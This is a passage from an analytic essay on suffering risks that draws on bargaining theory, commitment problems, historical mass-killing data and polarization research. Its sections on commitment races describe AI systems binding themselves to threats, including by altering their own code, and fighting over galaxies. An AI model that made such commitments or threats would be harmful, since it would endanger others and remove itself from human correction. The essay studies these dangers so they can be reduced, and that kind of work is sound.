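People treat a value as sacred when they refuse to trade it for anything else. The clearest example in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is the hill in Jerusalem that is Judaism's holiest site and also holds the Al-Aqsa Mosque, Islam's third holiest site. Some people on each side regard any concession as a betrayal. A Jewish extremist murdered Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 for being willing to give up land, and Islamists murdered Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981 after he made peace with Israel.

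Fearon doubted that any dispute is truly indivisible. States can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Clifton describes a more elaborate lottery from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries that trusted the same simulation of a war could award a disputed territory according to its result. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a real war, without the deaths.

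Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems. On this view, a lottery would settle the dispute if each side could trust the other to accept the result, but the loser can still go to war.

That seems right for two princes who want the same throne, but not for every believer. Someone who places infinite value on a holy site should still prefer a 60 per cent chance of getting it by lottery to the same chance by war, because the lottery also saves lives. He will refuse only if the lottery itself offends him, perhaps because it treats God's property as a prize. For such a person no fair procedure is better than fighting, so sacred values of this kind can rule out a deal even if the loser is guaranteed to comply.

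However, they need not lead to war. If one government controls the hill, a judge can award it to one side or make them share it, and the losers may riot but cannot send an army. Much also depends on what people hold sacred. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that someone who treats human rights as sacred asks only that others avoid things like killing and torture, which leaves them free to live in many different ways. Someone who demands that everybody obey a long list of religious rules leaves others very little room.

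### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when both sides would like to make a deal but at least one of them will have a reason to break it. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to take revenge later, because the victim would be dead.

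Attacking first can give states a similar advantage. In the earlier example, suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 of the territory to have no reason to attack, and B needs at least 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. These shares add up to 1.1, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, since Europe's powers had lived in peace before July 1914 with the same weapons. He thinks it more often makes other problems worse by reducing the range of deals that both sides would accept.

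Shifts in power create another reason to break promises. Suppose the disputed territory produces 1 unit a year for ten years. Each side loses 1 unit by going to war, and the winner gets everything the territory produces from then on. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning this year but, because A is growing, only a 20 per cent chance next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year. A war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8 to B, so A would not have to give B more than that over the remaining nine years. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8 to B, so it attacks now.

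A would have been willing to promise B 70 per cent of the territory's output every year. That would have given B 7 and A 3, leaving both better off than if they fought. But A would have had no reason to keep the promise the next year. B fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it fears an attack. Powell finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, and in each case the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

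In all these examples, a sheriff or a court that could make people keep their word would solve the problem. Shared impartial aims would also solve it, because A would then not want to exploit its strength.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism makes commitment problems worse because people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. If a fanatic thinks you are evil, you will probably believe his threat to kill you unless you help him, but you may doubt his promise to protect you in exchange for your help, because he thinks you deserve to die. In 1939 the Finns refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Soviet Union invaded. Hitler later broke his own pact with Stalin.

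These are only a few cases, and plenty of leaders who were not fanatics have broken treaties. But the mechanism is plausible, and the collector's threat shows how much it could matter. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a chance *r* that he will torture the minds even if she pays. Her expected loss is then 10 + 50*r* if she pays and 50 if she refuses, so she will pay only if *r* is below 0.8. She might therefore pay a greedy collector whom she hardly trusts, but she would have no reason to pay a fanatic who was sure to torture the minds anyway, so his threat would fail and he would torture them.

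### The race to commit first

The problems described so far arise because people cannot make their promises binding. Being able to make binding commitments is also dangerous, because each side may rush to commit before the other does.

Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window will win, because the other then has to choose between losing 1 and losing 10. Both drivers therefore want to throw out their wheels as early as possible, and if they do it at the same moment, they crash.

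Kokotajlo fears that AI systems could get into a similar race. He describes agents who care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and will give in to any threat they believe. Such an agent gains a lot by committing itself before others have learned about it, so it has a reason to commit before thinking carefully.

He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying slightly differently. Each takes its standard from a different mathematical theory of fair bargaining, and his example works even if both theories are quite reasonable. The systems have 100 galaxies to divide. The first can use all of them, while the second has no use for more than 50. Under the solution proposed by John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each gets 50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution,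 each gets the same fraction of the most it could use, here two thirds, so the first gets about 67 galaxies and the second about 33. If the first system has bound itself to punish anyone who offers it less than 67, and the second to punish anyone who offers it less than 50, their demands total 117 galaxies, and they cannot avoid a war with only 100 to divide.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that would let them see it. He also argues that ruinous threats, though fairly rare among people today, could be more common among AI systems, because an AI system could make a lifelong commitment by altering its own code, which no human can do. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against. He called his claims "weakly held" in 2019, but wrote later that they had stood the test of time.

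There is still no agreed solution. In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system could resist this pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author found what he called a potentially fatal flaw. He still thought his method might keep a small excess in the two sides' demands, such as the 17 galaxies here, from leading to disaster.

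People can usually make only certain commitments, and only in certain circumstances. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä gives the example of lending an expensive camera, which feels safer with a sibling than with a stranger because you will keep seeing your sibling. Leskelä is more interested in methods that would let an AI system bind itself to almost anything. Such a system could make both its promises and its threats believable, which would help avert preventive wars but also help blackmailers.

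Transparency can also both hinder and help threats. Clifton notes that a country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while it is still being built. But a commitment like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver can see it, so secrecy removes one reason to make it.

Clifton also discusses "surrogate goals", Baumann's idea for making threats harmless. The neighbour would change her own values so that she minded something meaningless, such as the creation of a particular kind of metal sphere, as much as she minds torture. If making spheres took slightly fewer resources than torture, the collector would threaten her with spheres instead. She might still have to give in, but if the bargaining failed, he would make the spheres and nobody would suffer. The scheme works only if he believes that she really minds the spheres, and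 if she does not become easier to blackmail in other ways.

### Powers that want the same thing

If ten independent states all wanted as little suffering as possible, they could not enrich themselves by threatening one another with torture. The state making the threat would hate the torture as much as the victim would, and it would not want the victim's resources for any purpose the victim rejected. Dividing power widely among these states would therefore not create this danger.

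These states might still fight. One of them might believe that its neighbour's computers contain billions of suffering minds, while the neighbour believes that the programs feel nothing. If the first state cannot persuade its neighbour, it may decide that invading is the lesser evil. A difference of belief can also make threats possible again. A state that was sure its plan would prevent a vast amount of suffering might threaten to cause a small amount unless the other states adopted the plan.

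Mistrust is another danger. A state that planned to conquer everybody would also claim to be compassionate, so other states could not rely on such claims. If striking first gave a large advantage, even a small suspicion might start a war. AI systems may one day be able to inspect parts of one another's workings. Clifton thinks this would probably change how much they could trust each other's commitments.

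Shared values also don't protect people whom all ten states want to hurt. If the states agreed that heretics should suffer forever, they would have no reason to threaten each other over it and would work together to inflict that suffering.

Two powers could also have opposed aims without putting anyone at risk of torture. If one wanted only paperclips and the other only staples, each could threaten to destroy the other's stock. Sentient beings might still die in the fighting, but neither power would have any reason to make them suffer on purpose, because a threat to cause suffering is useful only against someone who wants to prevent it and can meet the blackmailer's demands.

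### Threats under a single government

A government can protect its citizens from one another's threats without making them agree. It can punish a kidnapper whether or not he gets his ransom, which deters anyone who fears prison. Clifton points out that the law also enforces some commitments and not others. Courts will enforce a contract to deliver goods, but a blackmailer cannot ask the state to lock him up if he fails to carry out his threat. A common authority can thus make promises more believable without doing the same for threats.

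Punishment does not deter everyone. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, interviews with failed suicide bombers suggest that many literally believe in heaven and hell, so courts have little to threaten them with. The police have to stop such people before they act. This could be harder if a private citizen could hold digital minds hostage on a computer at home, since he would need no army and his victims would be easy to hide. To prevent this, a government might have to inspect every powerful computer, and those inspections would be very useful to a tyrant.

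Larger factions can threaten to secede or start a civil war. If a province's soldiers would fight the capital on its orders, Fearon's model applies to the province as it does to a state. He mentions the Chechens, who may have fought Russia to show that they were hard to subdue, even though they expected to lose.

A government can also threaten its own people, and this doesn't require divided power. A dictator with no rival anywhere may torture one dissident to frighten a thousand others. He only needs victims who want something different from what he wants and who are able to disobey. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges that the torture in the camps of Hitler, Stalin and Mao served partly to deter and control people, but suggests that the camps were probably crueller than this required. A ruler whose AI systems did all the work would need his subjects' obedience less,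 and might have less reason to terrorise them. But they would also have nothing to bargain with if he wanted to hurt them for some other reason.

### Threats to a singleton

Clifton writes that a single dominant actor seems preferable at first sight for avoiding conflict, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". He adds that the question is probably more complicated, because international relations scholars have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest.

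The transition may be the most dangerous part. If one country were about to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would have the same reason to attack as B, whose chance of winning was about to fall from 70 to 20 per cent. The leader might sincerely promise to treat them well, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. Rivals would have less reason to attack if the change were gradual, or if it left them with some lasting control over the leader's AI systems.

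Even a secure singleton that ruled a billion galaxies might eventually meet an equally powerful singleton from another civilisation at the edge of its territory. If only one of them was compassionate, they would be in the position of the collector and his neighbour, with nobody above them to enforce a deal.

Some decision theorists also think agents might bargain without any contact, if each could predict how the other would reason. They call this acausal trade. If it is possible, a singleton could receive threats of a sort from civilisations it will never meet. Kokotajlo thinks acausal trade would make commitment races much worse, but he is not certain it is real. The possibility of acausal trade should probably carry little weight in a choice between one government and many.

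### Necessary for what?

These models support the narrow conclusion that threats require parties who want different things done, because their values or beliefs differ. A threat of suffering also requires a victim who cares about that suffering, whether his own or others', and a threatener whom nobody can stop. Wars require at least two sides with their own forces. But a ruler who wants people to suffer can torture them without any disagreement, rival or commitment device.

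None of this makes conflict inevitable. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon acknowledged that states always have secrets and never have a world government above them, so these facts alone cannot explain why they fight in one year and make a deal in another.

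Improving how the parties bargain may therefore prevent threats from being carried out, even if the parties still disagree and no single ruler controls them. The Center on Long-Term Risk took this approach in 2021. It considered several agential s-risks to be among the largest s-risks in expectation, and thought that designing AI systems to cooperate better was one of the most promising ways to reduce them.

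## What the record of atrocities and wars shows

Models of bargaining explain how a threat or a war could come about, but we need actual cases to judge how much of the harm in history came from fanatics, unchecked rulers or rivalry between armed powers. There are many such cases from the last two centuries.

### Two centuries of mass killing

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* draws on a list of 116 mass killings since 1800. Each caused more than 100,000 deaths, and together they caused about 266 million. Ten of them account for 181 million deaths, or 68 per cent. Althaus and colleagues consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of those ten. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between great powers and King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed.

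They then sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which killed 253 million people in total, by regime type and by whether the killers were fanatics. Fanatical actors killed 174 million people (69 per cent). Totalitarian regimes killed 153 million (60 per cent), other authoritarian regimes 30 per cent, and democracies less than 3 per cent.

The most important judgement calls concern famine. The list includes the famine in Ukraine in the 1930s, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It leaves out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million deaths) and the famines of British India (25 to 30 million), on the grounds that nobody intended them. If we added Mao's famine to both the fanatical and the totalitarian totals, the shares would rise to about 72 and 65 per cent. If we instead added the Indian famines, without attributing them to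 fanatics or totalitarians, the shares would fall to about 61 and 54 per cent, which are still majorities.

Other choices matter less or are harder to check. The starting date excludes the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which were largely commercial and each killed over 15 million people, mostly before 1800. The totals for some nineteenth-century events include deaths from disease and hunger because the records are too poor to separate them. The authors say they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications.

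The 69 per cent and the 60 per cent also count mostly the same deaths. Fanatics in charge of totalitarian regimes killed 138 million people. This table is in millions, and its other figures are calculated by subtraction.

| | Fanatical | Non-fanatical or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 138 | 15 | 153 |
| Other regimes and groups without a state | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 174 | 79 | 253 |

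Fanatics killed 36 million people without a totalitarian state, which supports blaming beliefs, while the 15 million people killed by totalitarian regimes without clear fanaticism support blaming unchecked power. But both explanations fit the 138 million deaths that involved both, and the definitions make it even harder to choose. Althaus and colleagues follow the political scientist Juan Linz in defining a totalitarian regime as an authoritarian one that also imposes complete ideological control, so a regime needs a creed to count as totalitarian. Their definition of fanaticism includes a willingness to use any means, which is easy to attribute to someone who has already killed a million people.

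The authors reply that the beliefs came first. Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906, eleven years before he had a state to wage it with. That is good evidence that he did not invent the creed afterwards as an excuse, but it does not show that the creed would have killed millions without the state. By their estimate, hundreds of millions of fanatics are alive today, and nearly all of them will presumably never kill anyone. If mass murder on this scale usually takes both a murderous creed and a state that nobody can restrain, there is no sensible way to say how many of the deaths each one caused.

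### Does concentrated power kill?

R. J. Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, thought power was the main cause of mass killing by governments. "Power kills; absolute Power kills absolutely," he wrote in *Death by Government* (1994). He estimated that governments and similar groups murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, several times as many as died in battle. When he compared more than 200 regimes, the best predictor of such killing was how totalitarian, rather than democratic, a regime was. Involvement in war or rebellion was the next best predictor, and ethnic and religious differences explained little.

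Some of Rummel's totals are probably much too high. He attributed 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, and historians who have worked in the Soviet archives generally give far lower figures. Even if his numbers for totalitarian states were halved, they would still be far above those for democracies.

Rummel used "power" to mean a government's power over its own people, unchecked by elections, courts or a free press. C depends instead on how many actors can use force independently, so a world of 190 dictatorships would have the same C as a world of 190 equally strong democracies. Rummel's evidence is a reason to want checks inside a government, but it has little bearing on how many governments there should be.

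Places without a strong central government can be very violent too. Althaus and colleagues cite estimates that early farming societies lost between 277 and 595 people per 100,000 to violence each year, and hunter-gatherers between 103 and 124. The figure for the twentieth century, including both world wars and all the century's genocides, is about 75. Estimates for prehistoric peoples are uncertain, and those peoples differed from us in many ways besides their politics. Still, the estimates make it hard to believe that dividing power among many small groups is safe in itself.

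A list of atrocities also omits the regimes that never committed one. East Germany, for example, had a strict Marxist creed and one-party rule for forty years without carrying out a mass murder. The political scientist Barbara Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, dealt with this by studying 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities or their armed rivals set out to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group. (Harff calls it "politicide" when the victims are political opponents.) She then looked at what had distinguished these 35 episodes from the other 91 a year before the killing began.

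Her model has six risk factors. One is an "exclusionary ideology", meaning that the ruling elite holds beliefs that justify persecuting or eliminating some category of people. Another is autocracy, meaning that the chief executive faces few or no institutional limits. The others are past upheaval, an earlier genocide, rule by an ethnic minority, and low foreign trade.

An exclusionary ideology multiplies the odds of mass killing by 2.55, and autocracy multiplies them by about 3.4. (The paper's main table prints 3.50 for autocracy, but the coefficient next to it works out at 3.40.) A country in crisis with none of the six factors has a 2.8 per cent chance of mass killing, which is the same as odds of about 0.029. With both an exclusionary ideology and autocracy, the odds are

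0.029 × 2.55 × 3.40 ≈ 0.25

or one to four, a chance of 20 per cent.

| Risk factors in a country already in crisis | Chance of mass killing |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Exclusionary ideology only | 6.9% |
| Autocracy only | 9.0% |
| Both of these | about 20% |
| All six | 90% |

Harff's model is better evidence than the death tolls because it estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Exclusionary ideologies were twice as common in autocracies as in democracies, but Harff found enough exceptions to estimate the effects of ideology and autocracy separately. It would still be rash to conclude that autocracy matters more, because all the estimates from 35 episodes are rough and the one for ideology falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Her category of exclusionary ideology is also far wider than fanaticism, since it includes apartheid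 South Africa, anti-communist South Korea, and Turkey, which she counted because it excluded religious movements from politics.

The model is weaker as a forecasting tool. It sorted about three quarters of the cases correctly, but these were the same cases Harff had used to build it. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, tested it on more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. He also questioned two of the six warning signs, earlier genocide and rule by an ethnic minority, but did not single out ideology or autocracy. In *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, a separate study of the years 1800 to 2020, the economist Mukesh Eswaran (2021) found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with atrocities, and that religion had a stronger link than ethnicity.

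All but one of the 37 genocides and politicides on Harff's full list took place during or soon after a civil war, a revolution or the collapse of a government, when people were fighting over who would control the country. This doesn't fit the simple claim that concentrated power leads to mass killing, and neither does Rummel's own finding about war and rebellion. The most dangerous ruler seems to be one who is unchecked by courts or elections, faces an armed enemy, and decides to destroy the people that enemy depends on.

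Democracies have sometimes done the same. In 1989 Sri Lanka's elected government, close to defeat by Marxist rebels, let its army's death squads kill young men in villages that supported the rebels, and between 13,000 and 30,000 people died. In nineteenth-century Australia and the United States, white settlers held elections while they destroyed indigenous peoples who could not vote. A country can also stop being a democracy quickly. Pinochet and Marcos abolished democracy before the killings in Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972, which Harff's model failed to predict because both countries had been democracies a year earlier.

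Harff also tested whether ethnic diversity raised the risk and found no effect. Rule by a minority did seem to matter, although that is one of the signs Hazlett doubts.

### One, two or many great powers

None of this research shows how power should be divided between states. Scholars of international relations have argued about that for sixty years, mostly about what number of great powers makes war least likely.

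Kenneth Waltz thought war was least likely with two great powers. He argued that each then knows exactly whom to watch, and neither depends so much on an ally that the ally can drag it into a war, as Austria-Hungary dragged Germany in 1914. With more great powers, each can hope that another will deal with an aggressor, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. The number of relationships that can go wrong also grows quickly, because *n* powers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for two powers and ten for five.

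Karl Deutsch and David Singer drew the opposite conclusion in 1964. They thought that a state with several potential rivals cannot direct all its hostility at any one of them, and that an opponent on one issue may later be a partner on another.

William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a world with one great power was more peaceful than a world with two or several. He reasoned that the United States was so far ahead that no state could hope to replace it, which removed a long-standing reason for great-power war. The other major states also had less to fear from one another because the United States could tip any contest between them. Nuno Monteiro replied in 2011 that Wohlforth had overlooked smaller countries. A weak state that defies the only great power has no rival great power to protect it, so it has a strong reason to arm itself, and the great power has a reason to attack before it does.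 Monteiro calculated that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended.

Wohlforth and Monteiro could both be right, since Wohlforth was writing mainly about wars between great powers and Monteiro about wars against or among small ones. Great-power wars probably matter more to someone worried about the worst outcomes, because so much of the killing since 1800 happened in a few very large events. But there has been only one modern bipolar period, from about 1945 to 1990, and one unipolar period after it. Both came after the invention of nuclear weapons, which may explain the lack of great-power war better than the number of powers does. There have been more multipolar periods, but they include both the fairly peaceful decades after Waterloo and the two world wars.

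Mark Haas thinks beliefs explain much of this variation. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), he argues that leaders feel more threatened by a foreign government the further its ideology is from their own. They expect it to be hostile, misread its signals, and fear its success will encourage their opponents at home. What Haas calls "ideological distance" can change while the balance of power stays the same. In the 1930s, British and French politicians all faced the same German and Soviet armies, but many conservatives thought the Soviet Union was the greater danger and resisted an alliance with it, while many on the left wanted one. In the late 1980s, American leaders came to fear the Soviet Union much less as Gorbachev liberalised it, although it still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

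Haas later added "ideological polarity", the number of distinct ideological camps among the great powers. A world with many great powers might have one camp, two or several. In the 1930s there were liberal, fascist and communist camps, and Haas believes this made it harder for Hitler's opponents to unite, because the liberal and communist powers distrusted each other as well as him. If so, ideological diversity among the great powers helped Hitler.

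Concerns about power can still override ideology. Churchill allied with Stalin in 1941, and Nixon improved relations with Mao's China in 1972. Haas's evidence shows that beliefs affect whom leaders fear, but it gives less reason to think that beliefs always decide who fights whom.

### A peaceful quarter-century?

People who think a dominant power keeps the peace, including one side in the forum dispute about imbalances of power, can point to the years from 1990 to 2015. The United States was much stronger than any other country, and the great powers did not fight one another. Wars between states were rare. The handful that occurred included the Gulf War of 1991, the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

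Data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research centre that counts deaths from organised violence, are less reassuring. The program separates fighting that involves a government from fighting between other armed groups, and counts the deliberate killing of civilians in a third category, "one-sided violence". The Rwandan genocide of 1994, the worst slaughter of the period, falls into this last category, so a graph of battle deaths leaves out nearly all of it.

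Between 1998 and 2003, Rwanda and Uganda fought in the Congo against the Congolese government, which was supported by troops from Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia. The Uppsala researchers class this mainly as a civil war with foreign involvement, so it hardly appears in counts of wars between states. They also count only deaths from violence. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that the conflict and its aftermath caused 5.4 million deaths by 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. Other researchers have argued that this estimate is far too high because it assumes too low a death rate before the war.

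The violence also did not decline steadily. There were fewer conflicts in 2014 than in the early 1990s, but the Uppsala researchers Therése Pettersson and Peter Wallensteen reported that battle deaths that year were the highest since 1989, largely because of the war in Syria.

However, genocide became less common. Harff's list has 14 genocides and politicides starting in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s and four in the 1990s (in Bosnia, Burundi, Rwanda and Kosovo). At the end of 2001 only two were still going on, fewer than at any time in the previous thirty years.

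American dominance may not have caused the improvement. The Soviet Union's collapse removed a rival power and discredited a rival ideology at the same time, so we can't tell from this period which change helped. With the rivalry over, the superpowers also stopped arming opposite sides in places like Angola and Central America. Harff includes those among the conflicts in which outsiders had cared more about Cold War rivalry than about the victims.

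### Governments that share a creed

Democracies very rarely go to war with one another. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the evidence for this "democratic peace" as robust, even after researchers allow for other plausible causes. The evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general is weak, and they have often fought dictatorships.

This matters for the choice between one power and many because two democracies are still independent states with their own armies. France and Britain could each do the other terrible harm, but preventing it has not required putting them under one government. Dividing power among states therefore need not lead to war between them, at least when the states are democracies.

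But researchers disagree about what the right kind is. Some think that democracies share norms of compromise and expect the same from each other, which is an explanation in terms of values. Others think that voters and legislatures make it hard for a leader to start a war, which is an explanation in terms of power inside each state. The second explanation does not easily account for how readily democracies fight dictatorships. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested people's attitudes by asking them about a military strike on a country developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. People were less willing to attack the democracy because they found it less threatening and thought that attacking it would be more immoral.

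Sceptics point out that there were few democracies to fight each other before 1945. After 1945 most democracies were allies of the United States against the Soviet Union, so a common enemy may explain some of the peace between them.

Communist governments also shared an ideology but still fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, and China invaded Vietnam a few weeks later. Each government claimed to be the true heir of Marx, and none had a free press or an opposition that might have reassured the others about its plans. Haas would add that Soviet and Chinese communism had grown apart well before the fighting started. That may be right, but it makes his theory harder to test, because one can nearly always find some ideological difference between two governments after they become enemies.

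### Two large groups or many small ones

Civil wars provide the best test of whether diversity itself is dangerous, because there are many more of them than wars between great powers. Several studies found no link between a country's diversity and civil war, which puzzled researchers for years because they had expected more diverse countries to have more of them. Most of these studies used an index of ethnic "fractionalization", which has the same formula as V, with ethnic groups in place of creeds.

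In 2005 the economists Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, argued that this was the wrong measure. The political scientist Donald Horowitz had observed that very uniform and very mixed societies both tend to be less violent than societies in which a large minority faces a majority. They therefore used an index of polarization. If *π* is each group's share of the population, it is

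P = 4Σπ²(1 − π)

The term *π*(1 − *π*) is the chance that, of two people picked at random, the first belongs to the group and the second does not. V simply adds up these chances for all the groups. P first multiplies each one by the group's size, so that large groups count for more, and the 4 makes the highest possible score 1. Two equal groups score

4 × 2 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 1

and ten equal groups score

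4 × 10 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.36.

| Population | Diversity (V) | Polarization (P) |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0 |
| One group of 91% and nine of 1% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 1 |
| Guatemala (55% Ladino, 42% Maya, 3% others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Three equal groups | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Ten equal groups | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol applied both indices to 138 countries in five-year periods between 1960 and 1999, and controlled for income, population, terrain, exports and democracy. Ethnic polarization predicted civil war, but fractionalization did not. With both in the same model, polarization kept its effect and the effect of fractionalization almost vanished. Raising polarization from the average of 0.51 to Guinea's 0.84 nearly doubled the probability of civil war. Nine of the ten most polarized countries had a civil war in roughly this period, compared with four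 of the ten most fractionalized.

Their results for religion were less clear. Neither religious polarization nor religious diversity predicted war by itself. When the model included both, polarization raised the risk, and greater diversity seemed to lower it at a given level of polarization, though not quite to a statistically significant degree. For example, Sri Lanka and Korea had the same religious polarization, but Korea was more diverse and had no civil war in those years. The researchers suggest that rebels find it harder to organise when the population is split into many groups. The finding on diversity is close to what Voltaire claimed about England.

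Most of these studies count only conflicts above a certain number of deaths, so they don't show that diversity is harmless. Work by the economist Arcangelo Dimico suggests that they may find no link between fractionalization and conflict because that number is set too high. Diverse countries may have more small conflicts that never grow into civil wars.

It would also be a mistake to treat ethnic groups as creeds. Two communities can fight over land or jobs while agreeing about almost everything else, and Ladinos and Maya in Guatemala did not simply hold two opposed value systems. Nor does the index measure how much the groups dislike each other. Belgium, with its large Flemish and French-speaking communities, is fairly polarized by this formula but has settled its quarrels in parliament. Still, the research gives us a reason to ask how large the biggest groups are before asking how many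 there are. Going from one creed to two equal ones may be much more dangerous than going from two to ten.

### Who would punish people forever

Atrocities show what some people did with power, and surveys can give a rough idea of what others might want to do with it. The survey on eternal punishment in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is the most direct attempt to find out how many people want others to suffer forever. It covered 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the authors analysed the 1,084 who passed checks for attention, honesty and consistency.

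In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents consistently supported creating a hell for evil people, compared with between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. To count as consistent, respondents also had to choose "forever" in a separate question and apply it to at least 1 per cent of humanity. Slightly fewer people passed this test when asked instead whether they would personally build a system of endless pain for those who deserved it.

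Religion does not explain the pattern in any simple way. Pakistan, which is overwhelmingly Muslim, was in the lower group, and China, where most people are not religious, was in the higher one. Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), so many of the people who agreed were probably not strongly sadistic or fanatical.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. About two thirds of the original respondents failed the checks, including 87 per cent of those in Pakistan. Many of those who passed still contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever", and only about 10 per cent gave both answers and thought that at least 1 per cent of people deserved it. The authors suspect that some respondents took the question to mean little more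 than "Are you against evil people?"

Comparisons between countries are especially risky because participants came from different recruitment websites. Among Americans, 39 per cent of those recruited through one site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent of those recruited through another. The higher figures might partly reflect who signs up for paid surveys in China or Turkey. The 748 people who met stricter selection criteria gave similar but somewhat less punitive answers.

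Even if the true figure were 2 per cent, that would be well over a hundred million people. But saying in a survey that you want something is very different from doing it, and few of these respondents will ever have the power to try. The survey is some evidence of how values vary within a population, but not of which values rule it.

### What past states leave out

Past atrocities are good evidence that motives to inflict suffering exist. Large numbers of people have joined in killing and torturing those they considered evil, and some regimes continued when it no longer served a practical purpose. Nothing suggests that such motives will disappear on their own.

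However, death tolls are a poor measure of suffering. North Korea has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but most of its 26 million people live in poverty and fear, and it tortures prisoners in its camps. A ranking by deaths puts it below a massacre that was over in weeks. The camps are a more relevant precedent than massacres for a future in which rulers might keep their victims alive indefinitely, but we know much less about how many people have been through them or what happened there.

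The worst cases are also few, and they are not independent of one another. Hitler, Stalin and Mao account for a large part of the deaths since 1800. They were alive at the same time, Hitler and Stalin fought each other, and Mao borrowed much of his system from Stalin. If Hitler had died in the First World War, the share of deaths we attribute to fanatics might be quite different. That share depends heavily on three or four people, so a table with 116 rows can make it look more precise than it is.

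Until now, the harm anyone could do has also been limited, because no ruler could kill more people than were alive and every victim's suffering ended with death. An s-risk would far exceed that limit, and extrapolating historical trends to that scale requires a great deal of guesswork about technology.

The historical record may mislead us about how dangerous threats are. Since the 1950s, nuclear powers have threatened to kill hundreds of millions of people but have never done it. Such threats may be fairly safe, or we may have been lucky, and if one had been carried out there might be nobody left to compile the data. Lists of atrocities do not help, because they record how many people died and not whether anyone had made a demand first.

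We can compare democracies with dictatorships, and a world with two great powers with a world with five, but we have no cases of a singleton because nobody has ever governed the whole world. Even the most powerful tyrants had foreign enemies, borders that some people managed to cross, and soldiers who might disobey.

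## Where arguments go wrong by treating the two as one

There has never been a world government, so people who argue for or against one rely on general principles, many of which contain the word "pluralism". If the word changes meaning partway through an argument, the conclusion may not follow even when every premise sounds true. This mistake is called equivocation. One way to find it is to fix a single meaning and check whether all the premises are still true.

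### Many powers as a restraint on fanatics

A short argument for keeping several great powers runs like this:

1. Pluralism restrains fanatics.
2. A multipolar world is pluralistic.
3. Therefore, a multipolar world restrains fanatics.

People who accept premise 1 are probably thinking of something like Madison's large republic, where citizens of other creeds outvote the fanatics. "Pluralism" in premise 1 means value diversity, but in premise 2 it means division of power, because a multipolar world has several independent powers whatever they believe. The table shows what happens if the word has the same meaning in both premises.

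| Meaning of "pluralism" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value diversity | True where the other groups share in decisions and refuse to help the fanatics | False, since ten powers could share one creed |
| Division of power | Often true at the fanatic's borders, often false inside them | True by definition |

Neither row supports the conclusion. A valid version has to mention both what other powers can do and what they want:

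1. A fanatic who rules a territory cannot torment people there for long if another power is able and willing to stop him.
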